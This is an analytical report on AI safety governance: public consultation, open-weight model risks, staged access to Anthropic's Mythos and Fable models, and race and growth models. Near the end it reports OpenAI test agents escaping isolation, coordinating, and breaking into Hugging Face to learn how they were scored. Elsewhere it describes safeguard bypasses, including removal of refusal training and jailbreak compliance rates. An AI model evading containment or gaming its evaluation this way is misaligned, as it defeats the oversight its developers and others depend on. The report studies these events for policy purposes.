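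However, the government had already made fraud a priority in 2022, according to Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*. It issued strategy guidelines that year and updated them in 2023. The bills also increased penalties for scammers and gave the police more surveillance powers, neither of which was among the assembly's three measures. The assembly probably shaped the rules for platforms and made them easier to pass, but the government would have taken longer if it had not already wanted to act.

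Tang says that impersonation scam ads fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Elsewhere, Tang applied the same figure to deepfake investment scams rather than to ads, and attributed it to unnamed "official sources". In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Tang also said that deepfake ads had disappeared from Taiwanese social media.

That last claim, at least, is too strong. From May 2025, the city of Taipei sent Meta orders every day or two to remove fraudulent ads, according to *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In September 2026 the ministry was still describing how fraudsters used AI to mass-produce their material. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July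 2026, or more than 380,000 a month. This doesn't rule out a large improvement, since removing more ads could mean that fewer people saw them.

The amount of money people lost is a more useful measure. Taiwanese victims lost NT$8.9 billion to fake investment scams in August 2024, about 64% of all reported fraud losses that month, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. By October 2025, the monthly figure was NT$2.5 billion out of a little over NT$6 billion in total fraud losses, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Losses to fake investments therefore fell by 72%, while losses to all other fraud fell by about 30%. The deepfake ads were selling fake investments, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if the law worked.

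It is not strong evidence, because the monthly series begins in August 2024, after the law took effect. There are no earlier months to compare, and the first month may have been unusually bad. Taiwan was also fighting fraud in other ways. Police broke up more than 2,000 fraud rings and arrested nearly 16,000 suspects during seven months of 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan dismantles 2,000 fraud rings in 7-month crackdown* (2025), and some of those rings presumably sold fake investments.

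Losses also fell elsewhere, including by about 18% in Singapore in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). Taiwan's improvement has at least lasted. Washinmura's *MOI* (2026) reported that total losses there in April 2026 were 36% lower than a year before. The number of cases fell by only 13%, so the average loss per case also fell.

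Even so, Taiwan's assembly is the best example here of public input that was quick and probably made people safer. The law put almost no burden on AI developers because it regulates advertising platforms, not model training. The platforms have to check who their advertisers are.

### Was the input cheap because it had little power?

None of the companies gave participants a say over release dates or the scale of training. They asked about a finished or nearly finished product and kept the right to ignore the answers. Such an exercise can hardly slow a company down, and the companies differ too little in how much power they gave participants for a comparison to show how much delay more power would cause.

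The experiments give a fair idea of how much time and money a consultation takes. Suppose a company spends four weeks testing a new model for hazards before release. A two-week consultation like the one Konya's team designed could run during those four weeks without delaying the release. It would cost about $10,000, which is trivial beside the cost of training a leading model. If the participants then voted for three more months of testing and the company had to comply, their decision, rather than the consultation, would delay the release by three months. No company has risked finding out what participants would decide if they had that power, but American towns that could refuse data centers often did.

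Advisory input may also bring smaller benefits than shared power, since shared power was the most reliable predictor of environmental protection in the cases Newig's group studied.

The organizers know about this objection. Huang and colleagues present their method as a starting point, and write that it doesn't address organizational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them. OpenAI likewise calls its survey a first step, and argues that a model's default behavior is worth consulting people about because defaults are powerful. That is reasonable when so many people use the same few models. A rule about how a chatbot discusses vaccines could matter more to most of them than the month the next version comes out.

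*Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, points out that companies are already deploying agents while others debate how much freedom agents should have, so the decisions are being made anyway. On this view, the realistic alternative to quick, advisory input is no input. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) starts from the observation that decision makers don't usually listen to the public. It proposes turning people's experiences with AI into evaluations, since companies and governments already use test results to make important decisions.

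These answers justify running the experiments, but they don't meet the objection about what the experiments' ease proves. A company that finds it easy to ask people how a chatbot should behave has learned very little about what it would give up by letting them set its release schedule.

Tang now wants to give the public influence over that kind of decision. In their essay on a global citizens' assembly, Landemore and Tang compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag if everyone cooperates, but who will each settle for a hare if they expect someone else to leave. In their view, the companies and governments would all prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race, but none will slow down without assurance that the others will too. They argue that this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. Evaluators that the companies engage, and that apply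 the companies' own risk thresholds, can't be that witness for a rival government.

If they are right about what the companies and governments want, an assembly could help those companies and governments slow down without forcing any of them to. If some would rather win the race than slow down together, an assembly without power over them would probably change little. Giving it that power would provoke the resistance that the companies' own consultations have so far avoided.

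## Wider access to powerful models and the risk of misuse

Public participation and safety seem hardest to reconcile when deciding who can use powerful models. If one person could use a widely available model to kill millions, everyone else's responsible use would do little to offset the harm. How serious this risk is depends on the model and on what people can already do without it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

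The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

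His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that building a bomb would be so difficult.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Governments today can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and they can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that a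 few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Restricting public access helps mainly against black balls that, like the easy bomb, put mass destruction within reach of individuals. But a weapon that gave an advantage to whichever great power struck first would be dangerous even if only two governments had it.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a given technology. If the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, and so on, halving the 8,000 would reduce the risk by only about 8%, because 4,000 attackers would be enough in nearly all the same cases. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

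If one person in a million would use a dangerous tool to attack others, keeping it from half the world would barely help, because thousands of would-be attackers would still have access. Limiting it to 100,000 people would leave an average of 0.1 would-be attackers among them, even if nobody vetted the users.

Such tight limits may work only for a while. Bostrom points out that a new technology may need rare expertise or special equipment at first, so screening the people who work with it could help for several years. Later, others may rediscover the idea or find easier ways to use it. For the hardest cases, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. At $140 per person, this would cost roughly a trillion dollars a year worldwide.

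The Collective Intelligence Project's whitepaper describes this as a case for total global surveillance, which overstates Bostrom's position. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He deliberately leaves the drawbacks of surveillance for others to weigh. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. An AI company does something similar when it keeps a model on its own servers and watches for misuse.

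In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making easy mass destruction steadily more likely, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Constant surveillance could also radicalize people, enlarging the group it was meant to stop, and a government with that much power might abuse it.

A more basic limitation is that the hypothesis concerns what will happen "at some point", so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. It also can't show that any particular AI model is a black ball, because that requires evidence about the model itself.

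### The unilateralist's curse

Wider access can also cause harm when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member wants to take the step only if it would benefit the world, but estimates the benefit with some error. If the step is harmful, it will happen whenever at least one member overestimates the benefit enough to take it.

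The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Suppose N actors can each release a harmful technology, and each wrongly decides to do so with probability p. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

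P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of making a harmful release, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one actor, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Adding actors therefore raises the risk even if none of them becomes more reckless.

Shared decisions have the opposite effect. The table shows what happens when ten actors need a certain number of approvals before anyone can go ahead, assuming each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial technology.

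| Approvals needed out of ten | Harmful technology released | Beneficial technology blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 26% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 (everyone) | Almost 0% | 65% |

A majority rule reduces the chance of a harmful release from about two in three to about one in 6,800. Even requiring two colleagues to agree would prevent most of the mistakes. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one overly pessimistic member can block a good technology. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

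The unilateralist's curse is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority vote depends on the middle of the group's opinions, but when any member can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic opinion, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows.

Actors who can't consult each other can still allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates the technology's value to be above zero. If the typical error in an estimate is 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. This requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to be equally cautious.

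These results assume that the actors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that a flawed safety test has a 5% chance of misleading all ten actors at once, and the rest of their errors are independent, so that each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance that someone acts alone falls from 65% to about 45%, but the chance that a majority approves rises from 0.015% to 5%. If AI developers rely on the same tests, voting still helps a great deal, but less than the table suggests.

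The unilateralist's curse is a reason to share the decision to release a model, but voting does nothing to restrain someone who already has the technology and wants to cause harm. The existence of such people, called the "apocalyptic residual", is a reason to limit who can use the model after its release.

Critics have a good historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't support their advice to conform. Dissidents often did things that most of their contemporaries opposed but later generations valued. As a counterexample, Bostrom and colleagues describe Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The model can't be used to estimate how often people who act alone cause harm, as Austin did, and how often they are visionaries.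 It gives the chance that a harmful technology will be released, but the people deciding whether to release a technology don't know if it is harmful.

### What open-weight models add

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, give people the fullest access. Any developer can release one without asking the others, which is the situation in the unilateralist's curse.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. But an average over many tests can hide a larger gap in one skill, and for safety the gap matters most in skills such as hacking and designing viruses.

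A more specific comparison came in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. On these tasks, the bypass gave attackers no abilities they couldn't get from a model they could already download. These results don't show that Kimi matches Fable 5 on harder attacks, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

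A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what people can already do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure the worst that someone could do with them. They trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The altered model was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

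That is reasonable evidence for one release, although OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to publish. But developers who repeat the same comparison for many releases could approve a large increase in risk. If each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless compared with the one before, but the danger almost doubles after 14 releases.

People who can alter a model can remove its ordinary safeguards. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, a team led by Pranav Gade undid that training in one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, without reducing its general abilities. Users can get around the refusals of some open-weight models without altering them. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests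 when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of further training on the missing material, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

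### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that access also makes people safer. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, study its internal workings, and repeat an experiment later on the same version. Closed models get outside scrutiny too, but the company decides who gets early access. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

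The argument that wider access helps defenders is strongest for software, because whoever finds a flaw can usually fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations its Mythos Preview model to search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A hospital or volunteer project outside such a program has flaws in its software too, and an open-weight model may be the best tool it can get. The argument is weaker for biology, because learning how to make a new virus doesn't bring someone much closer to having a vaccine, let alone vaccinating everyone.

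Openness also limits how much power a few companies and officials have over everyone else. Fable 5 had safeguards against some requests about developing advanced AI, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up the field. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the company's cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with its views, and the limits on AI development requests as the damaging part. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, those limits let a leading AI company influence who can use its best model to compete with it. Governments can interfere too. In June 2026, a single US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer worldwide, which nobody could have done to a model that people had already downloaded.

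Someone who can switch a model off can stop it if it is dangerous, but could also switch it off carelessly or for political ends. Making the weights downloadable removes both possibilities. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much people trust whoever has that control.

### From fifty organizations to a public version

Under staged access, a developer gives a model to selected users first, and to more people once safeguards are ready. This is a compromise between releasing the model to everyone and keeping it secret. Anthropic's Mythos models are a clear example from 2026.

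| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic expanded the program | About 150 more organizations, if they met its requirements |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government imposed export controls | Nobody |
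| June 26 | The government approved some access to Mythos 5 | A set of US organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Everyone for Fable 5 |
| September 1 | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone for Fable 5.1 |
| November 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone for Fable 5.2, approved applicants for Mythos 5.2 |

Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, was unusually good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the model to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

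Nine weeks later the company released a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to offering the model to everyone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored each Fable conversation. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

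Three days later, the government ordered that all foreign nationals be barred from using either model, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government did not publish the letter. Outsiders therefore know the government's reasoning mostly through Anthropic.

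Anthropic says officials acted after learning of the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. It warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every company, LBC reported. That is probably true if any successful bypass justifies a shutdown, since Anthropic thinks no model can be completely resistant. But officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, and three days after the launch nobody could be sure it wouldn't.

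The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Users were without Fable 5 for 19 days, longer than the two weeks in the article's title. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

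Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes the same arrangement of one model in two forms, which the company kept in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anyone else can use Fable 5.2.

### Who still pays for the safeguards

For most users, the safeguards loosened the constraint. In April, programmers outside the 50 partner organizations couldn't use a Mythos-class model. By the summer they could use one for nearly everything, since more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

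In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by taking staff from other teams. Users also gave up some privacy, because the company began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks.

The 5% average also doesn't show which users lost the most. Fable 5 initially sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5% even though biologists could hardly use the new model. Yet Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own scientists. The company has since narrowed the biology safeguards and set up a way for researchers to apply for fuller access, though a large laboratory can handle an application more easily than someone working alone.

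Most people the classifiers interrupt are probably harmless. If 100 sessions in a million were malicious, and the classifiers triggered on 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, then 49,900 of the 50,000 interrupted sessions would be innocent. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. This tradeoff between access and safety is binding at any given level of accuracy, but a more accurate classifier would allow more of both.

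A security team and a criminal might use identical words to ask a model to find the weak points in a piece of software. No classifier, however accurate, can tell them apart from the request alone, so the company has to find out who is asking. Mythos requires an application for this reason, and some of the tradeoff now lies in deciding who gets access rather than which requests to allow.

The safeguards sometimes affect unrelated work too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) found in Anthropic's benchmark table that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The difference came from cybersecurity safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In November, the gap on a science version of the test was only 0.7 points (74.6% against 75.3%), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These are different tests,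 so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards now affect unrelated work less.

paddo also reports that whenever an attack succeeded in Anthropic's evaluations of the September model, it succeeded against the fallback model. This is reassuring about the strongest model, since attackers got only the weaker one's help. But it means that the safety of the whole arrangement depends partly on how dangerous the weaker model is, and each new generation of fallback model will be more capable.

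Nobody can be sure how much danger the safeguards prevent, particularly in biology. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams of experts use it on difficult projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days without that model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

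Staged access also works only until other developers catch up. If Anthropic's partners could fix 400 flaws a week, they would need 25 weeks to fix the 10,000 they found by June. If an open-weight model with similar skills appeared after 13 weeks, about the lag that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, 4,800 of those flaws would still be open to attack. Anthropic tries to slow other developers down by detecting attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers. But once another developer releases a comparable model without safeguards, restricting access to Mythos will no longer limit who has its abilities.

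## Whether faster AI development means less safety

Every week a leading developer spends on precautions reduces its lead. Speed can reduce safety in three ways, which people often treat as one.

If a company needs three months to test a model for dangerous behavior before releasing it, the release comes three months later. The company can shorten the delay by hiring more testers. It can also train its next model in the meantime, so testing may delay a product without slowing research.

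Safeguards may also make a model less useful, as Fable 5's filters did for biologists, however long the company spends on testing.

Finally, competition can discourage caution. A company may know how to make its model safer and have the staff to do it, yet decide not to because a competitor would take its customers. Spending more won't solve this if the competitor can spend more too. The company needs reason to believe that the competitor will also be careful.

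### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

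Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, B can overtake it by choosing just under 0.6. B will do so, because winning gives it nearly a 60% chance of success and losing gives it nothing. A then has to lower its own safety to stay ahead, and this continues until A reaches 0.3, when B could draw level only by taking no precautions at all. At that level, A wins the race but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

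With an enmity of 0.5, B would get something from A's success, and A could keep its safety at 0.6. In general, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far ahead can be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when capabilities are random. These are the chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

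| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about their capabilities all make a disaster more likely here. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to neglect safety.

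The percentages aren't forecasts. The model also can't show that safety slows AI development, because it assumes this by subtracting s from c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, makes the assumption explicit. If precautions didn't slow development, no team would gain by dropping them, and the race would be harmless however much the teams hated each other.

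*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies may keep racing no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Suppose a rival is certain to release an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a company's own AI carries the same risk. If only the first release adds risk, the company faces a 10% risk whether it waits or goes first, so it may as well try to win the race.

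That reasoning depends on the rival going ahead anyway, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. If a company's restraint makes its rival even somewhat more cautious, waiting lowers the risk, and the size of the disaster again affects whether the company should wait.

### Three economic models that disagree about speed

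Economists have also asked how fast a society should develop AI if one careful planner with no rivals could decide. They disagree, mostly because they assume the danger comes from different sources.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favors slow adoption at first. In its model, a planner doesn't know whether a new technology is dangerous, but becomes more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27%, and after ten, to 12%. Since businesses that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back, it makes sense to wait for some of this information before speeding up adoption.

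They also found that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Faster growth then means a later disaster would do more harm, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before adopting the technology.

The result depends on people learning about the danger while they wait. If they could find it only by using the technology, they would learn much less by waiting. AI is probably somewhere in between, since companies can learn a lot by testing a model privately, but some faults appear only when many people use it.

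In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop. In one example, each year of use makes consumption grow by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should stop when

growth rate ÷ yearly risk = value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

The left side is 10. Jones puts the right side at about 6 today, meaning that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The right side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for more income.

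The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption fade. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%. If the benefits fade faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to yearly risk is only 5, and the planner never starts.

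Jones also considered AI that makes people live longer. Someone with 100 years to live who could gain another 100 might accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death if they cared only about expected years of life. Extra years of life might justify such a gamble, but extra wealth can't easily do so, because another car matters little to someone who already has several.

Jones's planner can eliminate the danger by stopping, but can't make AI safer by working on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to thinking about AI this way, as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and asked whether it would be better to pause first. In August 2025 Houlden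 reported an error in the original code. After the correction, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it hadn't been before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach the most favorable conclusion about speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because they assume that dangerous technology already exists, so standing still is also unsafe. In their analysis, faster growth can lower the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and gets rich sooner, which makes people more willing to pay for safety.

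Suppose the world has a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe until it invents a protective technology 50 years from now. The total risk over that time is 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the wait is 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%. But if doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, the total is again 9.5%, and if it quadruples the yearly risk, the total is 18%.

So there can be a best speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that speed, going faster increases consumption and reduces total risk, so there is no tradeoff. Their 2024 version concerns an acceleration that speeds up every sector equally, which is different from a company doubling the pace of AI research without doubling the pace of vaccine manufacturing.

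Greater wealth might not lead to more safety either. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's earlier, sole-authored version of the work, one participant objected that even rich countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear each other. This is again the problem of a race between hostile teams.

The assumption that danger already exists fits some AI risks much better than others. People could make biological weapons before they had chatbots, so stopping AI research wouldn't make the world safe from engineered viruses, and AI might bring better defenses. But people can't lose control of a very capable AI system until someone builds one. Waiting is safe as far as that risk is concerned, and learning more in the meantime usually has some value.

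### What six months of waiting costs

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if an AI model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, waiting m months forgoes an increase of

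2^(m/3.6)

which is 21% for one month, roughly threefold for six months and tenfold for a year. The best public models can reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so six more months would take them to about 86.

The effect of that loss depends on who waits. If one company stops research for six months while its rivals continue, their models can then handle tasks three times as long as its own can. If everyone stops, nobody falls behind, and people get each improvement six months later. A company that delays a release but continues its research may lose six months of sales without losing any progress.

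The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The increase over six months is therefore between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

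A model's usefulness may grow more slowly than its horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, so a six-month delay may mean losing well under two thirds of the useful work that AI could be doing by then.

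Delay can still lead to deaths. Suppose a six-month delay postpones medicines that would save a million people a year, so 500,000 people die. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill 16,000 times as many. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 16,000. That is a very small reduction, but developers could also wait six months without making anything safer.

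### Signs that safety is falling behind

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test. The US Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents that September, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the break-in and wider patterns across the industry.

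OpenAI's containment clearly couldn't handle agents this capable, but the breach doesn't show that speed caused the failure. If another week of work on isolating the agents would have prevented it, OpenAI could have made them much safer with almost no delay, and the tradeoff was hardly binding. If reliable isolation would have taken a year, OpenAI faced a serious choice between speed and safety.

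METR's review of Anthropic is better evidence that the tradeoff binds. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that people don't want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

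If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, every improvement in capability removes some of that safety, and safeguards have to improve fast enough to replace it. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

Meanwhile, capabilities are advancing faster. METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that progress at the company is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that more than half of the speedup is probably due to AI doing research on AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

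Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If people recognize a warning months late, they have less time to respond, and at twice the old pace of development, AI advances twice as far during the delay.

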